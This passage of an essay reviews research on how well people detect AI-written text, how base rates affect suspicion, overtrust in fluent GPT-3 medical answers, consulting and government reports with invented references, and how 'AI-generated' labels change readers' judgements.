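A reader's ability to spot machine-written text can depend on which model wrote it. One of the five experts caught at least 87% of the machine's articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro. That reader took contractions and slang as signs of a person, and o1-pro used both. When the researchers also told o1-pro which giveaways to avoid, the same reader caught none of its articles. The other four experts continued to do well. The experiment shows that some people have this skill, but it is weak evidence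 of how common the skill is, because Russell and colleagues recruited four of the experts for their resemblance to an earlier top performer.

Using AI often is not enough by itself to make someone good at recognizing its writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. How often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy. Those given no feedback chose correctly 55% of the time and did worst when they felt most certain. They tended to think a person wrote whichever passage they found easier to read. A second group, told the right answer after each pair, chose correctly 65% of the time. The two studies are compatible if close attention to a model's prose is what helps, since someone can use a chatbot every day to look things up without ever editing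 a paragraph it wrote.

Knowing the person who might have written a text can also help readers tell whether a machine wrote it. Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, gave students three unlabelled sets of comments on their own assignments, one each from GPT-4, a small Llama model, and a teaching assistant or instructor. In a writing course, all seven students who responded identified all three sources correctly. They knew their instructor's style, and the instructor's comments quoted their reports and cited page numbers.

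In a much larger operating systems course, 80 students correctly judged whether comments came from a person or a model 69.6% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 67% they would have scored by marking everything as AI, since two of the three sets of comments came from models. Still, they could tell the sources apart to some extent, as they labeled 64% of the models' comments as AI and only 19% of the human ones. In an introductory programming course, 176 students labeled 44% of the models' comments and 29% of the human ones as AI, and they mistook GPT-4's comments for a person's about two-thirds of the time.

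Successful readers seem to have something specific to compare the text with, either a model's habits or a particular person's. Knowing the subject is a poor substitute. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists judging research abstracts in their own field were right 49.3% of the time. Abstracts follow a fixed pattern, which probably leaves little room for an author's habits to show. Readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* were right 83% of the time, perhaps because free-form answers vary more.

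The same explanation would also show why feedback failed in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments. They had customised their models to write profiles, and the output of such a model may have few distinctive patterns for readers to learn. Most readers can make neither kind of comparison when they read an impersonal setup guide by an unknown engineer.

### Suspicion in book reviews

Participants in all these experiments knew authorship was in question because a researcher asked them about it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for readers who raised the question themselves. The study covers 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer alleged that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted a score of 5 or more as an accusation. A blind check by hand matched the model's results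 on 49 of 50 reviews.

Accusations appeared in 38 reviews, or 4.4%. The rate was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books on generative AI and no higher than 6% for any other category. All 13 accusations concern three titles, and nine concern a single self-published book, so the 35.1% rate reflects a few books more than the genre.

Dibia proposes two ways readers come to suspect that a machine wrote a book. In one, the topic of a book about AI makes readers think of machine authorship, and they suspect it when the book disappoints them. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for books on history, self-help and gardening. These reviewers all had the same complaint, but the books still differ in other ways. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than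 those from established publishers, and they may well contain more machine-written text. Some of the extra accusations against AI books could be correct.

The other way readers decide is from visible signs of how a book was made. Gardening had the second-highest rate, at 5.7%, although the subject has no obvious link to AI. Reviewers there pointed to odd AI-generated pictures in a colouring book, photographs of the wrong plants, and an author who didn't seem to exist. Readers don't need to be good judges of style to notice such things, and others can check them. But only 7 of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify rested mainly on visible AI output or a doubtful author. Eight relied on prose style, seven on shallow content, and seven gave no evidence. The rest mostly cited poor writing or factual errors.

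Neither route explains the accusations against computer security books well. All six were against exam-preparation guides, which are formulaic because they follow published exam objectives, and none of the reviewers mentioned a visible trace. It is also unclear whether technical books in general attract more suspicion. Across the whole sample, reviewers accused technical books on subjects other than AI about as often as non-technical books. Among books published since 2023, however, they accused these technical books more than twice as often (7.2% against 2.9%).

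Dibia measured what reviewers claimed, and the study doesn't show how many of the books were machine-written. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being AI-written. Others cited bad grammar as evidence of AI, the opposite of what Russell and colleagues' experts had learned to look for. Some reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean that a book is dull. The sample also consists of prominent critical reviews, so 4.4% isn't the share of all readers who were suspicious. The count leaves out anyone who enjoyed a machine-written book and never wondered who wrote it.

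### Expectations and base rates

A reader's guess also depends on how likely machine authorship seemed beforehand. In a small experiment in Ramos's review, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it with 85% accuracy, while those without the warning were 52% accurate. Readers don't seem to work out the likelihood from the texts themselves. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated news items without being told that models had written about 98% of them. The average ratings still fell near the middle of the scale from "machine" to "human". The study had so few human-written items that it is a weak test of whether people can tell the two apart, but it shows that the mix had little effect on their judgements.

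The real proportion determines how often a suspicion is correct. Let *p* be the share of texts that are machine-written, *H* the share of those that a reader suspects, and *F* the share of human texts that the reader suspects. Then

chance that a suspected text is machine-written = *pH* ÷ [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

The LinkedIn readers in Joos and colleagues' experiment identified 43% of the AI-written texts as AI-written (*H*) and mistook 22% of the human-written texts for AI-written ones (*F*). Russell and colleagues' experts had an *H* of 93% and an *F* of 4% on GPT-4o's articles.

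| Readers | Machine-written texts | Of these, missed | Human texts falsely accused | Suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn readers | 100 | 57 | 202 | 18% |
| LinkedIn readers | 500 | 285 | 112 | 66% |
| Experts | 100 | 7 | 36 | 72% |
| Experts | 500 | 36 | 20 | 96% |

If one text in ten were machine-written, the LinkedIn readers would miss more than half of the machine-written texts, and four out of five texts they suspected would be by a person. Even the experts would be wrong about more than a quarter of the texts they suspected. These figures assume that readers would judge texts the same way whatever the share of machine-written ones.

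Readers who become more suspicious miss fewer machine-written texts but wrongly suspect more human ones. With the same *d*′ of 0.6, readers would have to suspect about 60% of human texts to catch 80% of machine-written ones. They give a machine text they miss whatever trust they give to people, and a human text they wrongly suspect whatever trust they give to machines.

Automatic detectors now make far fewer errors than most readers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested them on more than 36,000 documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the wholly machine-written texts, as did Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon with a single prompt. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs.) Text with mixed origins is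 harder to classify. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best model in a smaller test, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the prose as machine-written 81% of the time. The detectors in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also lost much of their accuracy on new kinds of text and the output of new models. Dibia cites a test in which leading detectors caught 97% of literary prose generated with ordinary prompts, but only 3% of the output of a model fine-tuned on an author's own books. A verdict of "human" is therefore weaker evidence than a verdict of "AI", and a reader who suspects nothing has no reason to run a detector.

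## When machine-written text passes as a person's

When people see a person's name on an explanation, they can reasonably assume that the author knows the subject, has checked the text and will have to answer for mistakes. If a model wrote the text, only some of these assumptions may hold. For example, an engineer who signs a model's setup guide without reading it will still have to deal with angry customers, but nobody has tested the steps. If she runs every step before signing, she has done the checking that readers expect.

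The figures invented for Petra's case show how much engineers' testing matters. The model's guides were wrong 15% of the time, and checking a guide was worthwhile if its chance of error was above about 8%. Suppose that engineers who test these guides before signing them correct four out of every five faulty ones. The error rate falls to 3%, and readers save time by following the guides unchecked. If the engineers sign without testing, the rate stays at 15%, but readers see the same names. If engineers tested half of the guides they signed, the average error rate is 9%, and a reader should check every guide herself. Skipping the check makes sense only if engineers have tested more than about 56% of them.

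### Medical answers from a hidden source

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied how people without medical training judge a model's answers to patients' questions. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as highly accurate if no physician chose no and at most two chose maybe. By this standard, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

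The researchers selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 of the model's high-accuracy answers and 30 of its low-accuracy ones. They ran three experiments with 100 people in each, and every participant read ten question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the 90.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer. They were right about 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the model's high-accuracy answers and 50% of its low-accuracy ones, which is about what random guessing would produce. Yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and it was highest, at 4.02, when they mistook a low-accuracy answer for a doctor's.

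In the second experiment, which left out the question of authorship, participants said whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 in several other ways, including how likely they were to follow it.

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy | Complete | Would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| Model's, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| Model's, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |

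The model's high-accuracy answers scored higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures, by statistically significant margins. Its low-accuracy answers scored about the same as the doctors'. Participants were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of answer.

If we count the high-accuracy answers as right and the low-accuracy ones as wrong, the rates at which participants called them valid give a *d*′ of about 0.5 and a threshold, *c*, of about −1.4, so participants distinguished only weakly between good and bad answers and were very ready to accept both. Like Petra, they had no answers of their own to compare the text against, and they were even more lenient than the readers in the invented example about labels.

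However, participants were only imagining themselves as the patient, so calling a wrong answer valid could not hurt anyone. They also said they would probably look for more information, with an average of 3.88 out of 5 after a low-accuracy answer and 3.94 after a doctor's. Someone convinced by a wrong answer might therefore still have checked it before acting on it.

### Preferring a text and accepting its errors

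Participants were not necessarily wrong to prefer the model's high-accuracy answers to the doctors'. Six physicians who didn't know who wrote the answers found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between the model's answers as a whole and the doctors'. Participants also found the model's answers easier to understand, although they were no longer than the doctors' and scored about the same on a standard readability formula.

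The formula probably misses what made the doctors' replies hard to read. For example, a football player asked how to tape his fingers to prevent injury. The doctor replied in misspelled half-sentences but warned that tape which rolls up can cut off circulation. GPT-3's reply was tidy but lacked this warning. The news site PsyPost, in an article on the study's published version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, notes that doctors usually contribute to such forums as volunteers and may not have been giving their best answers. A comparison with carefully written advice might have produced a different result.

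Readers' preference for the clearer text weakened only a little when that text was inaccurate, so it could do harm. They called 87% of low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of high-accuracy ones. Another patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's reply was that the surgery might help, though this was not guaranteed. The hedge makes the reply sound careful, and a patient has no obvious way to tell that it is about the wrong treatment.

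Even so, 87% is not a rate of misuse. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate went into the low-accuracy group, so some of those answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The graders also knew they were judging a model. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the model's answers significantly lower for accuracy. The six physicians who didn't know the source found no such difference. The graders' severity may therefore explain part of the gap between their ratings and the public's.

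GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models answer medical questions far more accurately, so the 44% figure doesn't indicate how often people get bad medical advice today. Shekar and colleagues expect readers to keep having trouble recognising bad answers. If readers accept 87% of bad answers, and 44% of all answers are bad, they accept 38 bad answers in every hundred they read. If only 5% are bad, they accept about 4. This assumes that a newer model's mistakes are as convincing as GPT-3's, but they could well be more convincing, since a better model writes better prose.

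### Adding a doctor's name

Participants in the second experiment saw no author's name, but the instructions asked them to imagine asking their doctor the question, so some may have assumed a doctor wrote the answers. The third experiment tested the effect of a stated source directly. At the start, the researchers randomly chose whether to tell each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source.

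Most ratings hardly changed, but the doctor label raised trust in the model's high-accuracy answers compared with both the AI label (*p* = 0.013) and the label for a doctor assisted by AI (*p* = 0.01). It had no detectable effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers (*p* = 0.49). Shekar and colleagues suggest that the extra trust requires both a doctor's name and accurate content. If so, putting a person's name on machine-written text would mostly help readers accept accurate text, and the worry about Petra's guide would be exaggerated.

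The experiment is too small to settle this. About 33 people saw each label, and each read only three or four low-accuracy answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Finding a significant effect on one kind of answer but not on another also doesn't establish that the two effects differ. And participants rated three kinds of answer in eight ways, so if the labels had no effect, about one of the 24 comparisons would still look significant by chance.

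There is no good evidence here either way on whether a doctor's name makes people accept bad medical answers. There is better evidence that people accept many doubtful answers with no name attached. When a text is fluent and readers cannot judge its content, they may accept it unless something gives them a reason to doubt it.

### False claims under trusted names

Outside the laboratory, readers have encountered invented sources and false claims in documents from a national government and two of the world's largest consulting firms.

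| Document | Published | Errors exposed | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system | July 2025 | August 2025 | admitted after the exposure |
| KPMG's report on AI in customer service | October 2025 | June 2026 | inferred from the errors |
| South Africa's draft national AI policy | April 2026 | April 2026 | admitted for editing, inferred for the false references |

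The official page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes the document as an independent assurance review by Deloitte. The Australian government paid Deloitte to check whether a system that automatically penalises jobseekers was working as the rules required, and the report found widespread problems with the system.

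The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors by checking the citations, and alerted the press. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded a journalist's enquiry to Deloitte, called the allegations serious and asked for a response by the end of the day.

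In the corrected version, released in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help prepare the report. It had not mentioned this in the original, as BusinessNow.mt notes. Rudge said the disclosure turned his strong hypothesis into a certainty, according to Torre News' *Deloitte caught filing $290k government report with AI errors*. The disclosure confirms that Deloitte used a model, but not which of the errors the model made. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$440,000 fee.

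### References that nobody checked

In South Africa, several groups of readers in turn seem to have assumed that someone else had checked a draft national AI policy. The Cabinet approved the draft, and the government published it in its official gazette on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were made up. One cited an *AI Policy Journal*, but the reporters could find no trace of it. Another cited an article in the real *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose managing editor replied that the journal had published no such article and had never had a contributor with the first author's surname.

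The communications department at first said the draft had "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. He said that the failure had compromised its credibility and that the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

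By then officials had drafted the policy, the department had reviewed it and the Cabinet had approved it. Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his side had given the department robust feedback from the first draft onwards. But Whitehead (2026) took the title of an article, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, from Malatsi's later account of the failure. People who read a policy draft closely may argue with its proposals but still trust its list of sources, because they assume the drafters have read those sources.

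At a parliamentary hearing in May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without telling anyone. That is not an admission that ChatGPT invented the references. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that Jordan-Dyani traced them to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but did not confirm that the false references came from it. If they did, the drafters had also accepted someone else's text on trust.

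The government then appointed seven outside experts to review the new draft, including its evidence and references, and the draft has been delayed until March 2027. TechCentral reports that less than a week before the department suspended its two officials, another South African department had suspended staff over fabricated references in a document the Cabinet had approved.

Readers who assumed that someone would be held responsible for these documents were right, since Deloitte repaid money and the officials were temporarily removed from their posts. But the threat of a penalty protects readers only if it makes authors check their work, and in these cases it did not.

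### Errors that other writers repeated

One section of *Total Experience*, KPMG's report on its annual study of how companies treat their customers, describes businesses around the world that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The section cites 45 references to support its examples. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, investigated them in *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found that only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 had reworded titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

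A claim can be true even if its reference is garbled, so GPTZero also compared the claims with the 33 sources it could identify. Twelve of the sources supported what KPMG had written, seven supported part of it and fourteen did not support it. For example, KPMG credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with AI agents that manage household appliances and car charging. The closest source is a press release about a Swedish start-up that Verbund's investment arm had put money into, and it mentions neither agents nor appliances. Another example is about the telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" in its source are human.

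According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times verified the errors in the report, and the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. It is therefore well established that the report contains false claims.

The evidence that AI produced these citation errors is circumstantial. GPTZero argues that a person would not consistently reword titles or list a source's subject as its author, and its own detector classified several of the examples as probably machine-written. The regularity of the errors is fairly good evidence. The detector's classification is weaker evidence, because critics have often faulted such tools for false alarms (Fortune, 2026) and GPTZero profits when people believe the problem is widespread.

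In the eight months before the exposure, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report and spread some of its claims. One was that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. Another KPMG publication from the same month gives the figure as 71%, so a journalist who looked it up would have found a discrepancy. GPTZero also found chatbots citing the report. A reader who sees the 55% figure in a trade magazine, under a journalist's name and attributed to KPMG, could easily conclude that both had checked it.

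### Errors that stay hidden

These documents became known because someone found the errors, and invented references are unusually easy to find. Anyone can search for a title or write to a journal, and GPTZero uses an automated search to pick out reports worth investigating. The faulty step in Petra's guide has no reference to look up. Checking whether sources exist would also miss some false claims that have references. KPMG's reference for its UBS example leads to a real article, but the article doesn't describe what KPMG wrote about. Known cases therefore overrepresent invented sources relative to wrong advice.

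These cases also don't show how common such errors are. Nobody has counted the machine-written reports published under a firm's name that contained no mistakes, or those whose mistakes no one has noticed. Well-known publishers attract more scrutiny, and one discovery prompts people to look for others. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* lists similar incidents at the accounting firm EY and two law firms. A run of such stories could mean that errors are becoming more frequent or that more people are looking for them.

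An invented reference is also weak evidence about who wrote the rest of a text. Fortune describes conference papers that passed peer review with such references in them, so even specialist readers had missed them. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, estimates that about half of those papers were probably machine-written or had relied heavily on AI. For the other half, researchers may have written the text themselves and used a model only for the references.

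People also misquote judgments and cite papers they haven't read. GPTZero's definition of a machine-made citation excludes mistakes that a person could plausibly have made, such as misspellings and dead links, so its counts cannot show whether reports written with AI are less accurate than reports written without it. To find out, someone would have to check every reference in a random sample of consulting reports, including some written before firms had language models.

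## What an AI label does to belief in right and wrong text

Labeling AI-written text is an obvious way to keep readers from mistaking it for a person's. The European Union's AI Act and Chinese regulations require labels on some AI-generated content, and supporters of such rules hope that labels will lead readers to examine it more critically. If readers do so, a label should lower belief in wrong text more than in right text.

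Most experiments on labels ask people to rate texts rather than accept or reject them. The gap between the average ratings of right and wrong texts then roughly measures how well readers discriminate between them, and a fall in both ratings suggests a stricter threshold for acceptance. Many experiments use only accurate text, so researchers cannot tell whether a label changed readers' discrimination or their threshold.

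### True and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested both true and false news headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans saw eight true headlines from mainstream outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking sites. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw a version by ChatGPT. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were on a six-point scale, and the other half said how likely they would be to share them.

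When all of ChatGPT's headlines carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", participants rated their accuracy 0.21 points lower. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and putting the label on human-written headlines lowered their ratings by a similar amount. Without labels, participants could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, rating the true ones 1.32 points higher. The label made participants slightly more skeptical of both but did not widen that gap.

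The penalty is small. Altay and Gilardi found an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label. When neither version had a label, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the AI label roughly cancelled the advantage of ChatGPT's wording. Labeling some headlines as AI-generated had no detectable effect on the unlabeled ones, whereas earlier research on fact-checking found that marking some false stories as false made people believe the unmarked ones more.

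A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers take the label to mean. The researchers told one group that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity, and another that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. Neither description had a detectable effect on ratings. A third group was told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and its ratings fell by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point drop in a group that saw the label with no explanation. So people seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no journalist was involved. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every labelled headline and so doesn't help readers find the false ones.

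### Sound medical advice

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people. Every participant read the same four answers to patients' questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited them and checked their accuracy. The researchers attributed the answers to a physician, AI, or both working together.

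In the first experiment, participants rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when it was labeled as coming from AI rather than from a physician. A random reader who saw the physician's label would rate it higher than a random reader who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The label for joint work, the only true one, lowered reliability ratings just as much. Readers found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels.

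In the second experiment, 1,230 British participants also said how willing they would be to follow the advice. The two labels that mentioned AI lowered their willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations. If 70 of every 100 readers would follow advice under a physician's name, a drop of this size would leave about 58. Because the advice was sound, the other 12 would all be cases of disuse.

Participants in the second experiment could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Similar shares did so in the AI group (18.5%) and the physician group (19.3%). However, saving a link shows curiosity about a tool, and someone curious about a chatbot may still decline to follow its advice.

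Since all the advice was correct, Reis and colleagues could not test whether the AI label would also have made readers less likely to believe bad advice. They also had no group that saw the advice without a label, so they could not tell whether the AI label lowered ratings or the physician's name raised them.

### A news article with and without a label

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested the effect of an AI label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Most experiments of this kind recruit volunteers from online survey platforms. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of the participants, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

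The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced participants' interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on their support for it or on their general concern about online misinformation.

Wang and colleagues explain the penalty mainly by algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement that Dietvorst and colleagues described. If algorithm aversion is the cause, reminding people about algorithms should make the penalty larger. Before the article, a random half of the participants read a short description of generative AI and its growing use in the news. The description reduced the label's penalty on accuracy ratings by 0.16 points, from roughly 0.24 to 0.08. This result fits unfamiliarity with AI better than a settled dislike of algorithms. In mid-2024, 53% of participants said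 they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design which explanation is right. If unfamiliarity was the cause, the penalty has probably shrunk since then.

The experiment cannot show whether the label helped readers tell true text from false, because no version of the article was false. It used a one-sided version, which described only the benefits of a basic income, and a balanced version, which also covered the costs. A label that made readers more discerning might have lowered the perceived accuracy of the one-sided version more, but this label lowered both by about the same amount. This is only weak evidence that the label did not make readers more discerning, because a one-sided article can be accurate in everything it includes.

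### Arguments that change people's minds

A reader may rate an article as less accurate and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an AI-written argument for it. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model trained in US policy had generated the argument, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

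Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Among those who saw none, 39% thought a person had written the argument, 31% thought AI had, and the others were unsure. The arguments moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly affect this shift, participants' judgments of the argument's accuracy, or their willingness to share it.

The results don't rule out a modest effect. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have reduced the argument's persuasive effect by up to 18%. Compared with the human expert label, it could have reduced the effect by up to 30%. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe their label, the AI group moved 1.82 points less than the human group, just short of statistical significance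 (*p* = 0.063). But they excluded 57 people from the human group and only 29 from the AI group, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

Gallegos and colleagues' finding of no accuracy penalty also conflicts less with the headline experiments than it seems to, because their experiment could easily have missed a penalty of similar size. They chose their sample size to detect a 3-point difference in support for the policies, and Altay and Gilardi found accuracy penalties of about 2 and 3.7 percentage points for ChatGPT's headlines.

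Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their arguments before showing them to readers, so their study can't test whether a label affects how well people tell right text from wrong. Even with the errors left in, the outcome would be hard to score, because coming to favour paying student athletes is not a mistake in the way that typing a wrong command is.

Later work on chatbots also found that people can notice an AI label and still be persuaded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), conversations with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. Almost everyone (97.8%) remembered the label afterwards. A statistical test ruled out the label changing the chatbot's persuasive effect by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

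### Science posts in China

An experiment in China suggests that an AI label can make readers worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. Between March and May 2024, 433 people each rated the credibility of eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Four posts were about food safety and four about preventing heart and eye disease. GPT-4 wrote all eight from articles on an official site that debunks scientific rumours. Half of the posts gave the correct explanation, and half presented the rumour as true. Any post could appear with or without a red notice at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

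The notice raised belief in the false posts and lowered belief in the correct ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The figures below come from their statistical model and show ratings on a five-point scale, relative to correct posts without the notice.

| | No notice | AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posts | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.84 | −0.12 |

The notice lowered readers' ratings of correct posts by 0.21 points and raised their ratings of false posts by 0.71. Readers rated correct posts 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, but slightly below them with it, a difference that was not significant. Readers who saw the notice no longer distinguished between the two, so they would have been prone to both misuse (trusting false posts) and disuse (distrusting correct ones).

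People with more negative attitudes to AI lowered their ratings of labelled correct posts more than others did. On food safety, they also raised their ratings of labelled false posts less. The increase was 0.69 points among participants who were relatively hostile to AI and 1.42 among those who were relatively favourable. Participants who felt more involved in a topic were not consistently better protected against these changes.

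The researchers suggest that readers think of machines as objective, so the AI label lends authority to claims that sound factual. They suggest that correct explanations lose credibility because readers expect them to show a human expert's judgement and care. They also say that public discussion of AI in China is unusually optimistic, which might explain why Western experiments have not found the same pattern. They didn't test any of these ideas. It is also unclear why a machine's supposed authority would help a false claim about food but not a correct one.

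The result calls for caution because each topic had only two false posts, so a single unusual post could have a large influence. Ratings of false posts rose by an average of 1.05 points on food safety, which implies a rise of only about 0.4 on heart and eye disease. The researchers had also picked correct posts that an earlier group found credible and false posts that it found unconvincing. If the notice merely made people answer more haphazardly, both sets of ratings would have moved towards the middle of the scale. This may explain part of the result, but it cannot explain all of it, because ratings of the false posts moved more than three times as far as ratings of the correct ones.

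The participants were also mostly young and well educated. About half were in their twenties, and 85% had a degree. No direct replication seems to have appeared. Altay and Gilardi's American participants, who also judged true and false items, lowered their ratings of both.

### Flawed arguments under different labels

In the experiments so far, readers needed to know something about food, medicine or the news to judge whether a text was right. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tried to avoid this by asking people to judge reasoning instead. Their 505 American participants first read a short introduction to logical fallacies, then rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Sixteen comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a claim as true because most people believe it. At the start, the researchers either told each participant who had written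 all the comments or said nothing about the author.

| Stated author | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Ratings of the sound comments hardly varied with who participants thought had written them, but ratings of the flawed ones were almost a full point higher when participants thought a person had written them, with or without help from AI. This narrowed the ratings gap between sound and flawed comments by about 70%. Participants were worse at telling the two apart, not just more lenient, since more lenient readers would have rated the sound comments higher too.

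By contrast, the AI label made no significant difference compared with no label. Readers who saw it were much better at spotting flawed reasoning than those who saw the human label, but not significantly better than those who saw no label. Without the unlabelled group, Nahar and colleagues might have concluded that AI labels make people more discerning.

The two mixed labels had very different effects. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and a machine polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. The effect seems to depend on whose ideas readers think they are judging. "Human with AI assistance" accurately described all the comments, so readers given a true label were nearly as poor at spotting fallacies as those given a false one.

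Participants who saw either of the labels that put the human first finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues conclude that these readers relied more on a quick impression. These participants were just as confident in their ratings as the other labelled groups. The researchers also gave the comments and labels to three language models, whose ratings of flawed comments changed little between labels.

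Nahar and colleagues found that a human label helped only the bad text. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Shekar and colleagues, whose doctor label raised trust in the more accurate medical answers and had no detectable effect on the less accurate ones. Nahar and colleagues' experiment was larger and its effect much clearer, but the effect is also surprisingly big, at 0.95 points, almost six times the penalty that Wang and colleagues measured on a scale of the same length. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that figure. Half of the comments also contained a fallacy, which makes them an unusually bad sample, and a person can reason badly and still reach a true conclusion.

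### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what they compared the AI label with and in whether they included any wrong text.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Effect on right text | Effect on wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | no label | rated lower | rated lower |
| Reis and colleagues | physician | rated lower | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | no label | rated lower | not tested |
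| Gallegos and colleagues | no label, human expert | no clear change | not tested |
| Science posts in China | no label | rated lower | rated higher |
| Nahar and colleagues | no label | no clear change | no clear change |
| Nahar and colleagues | human | no clear change | rated lower |

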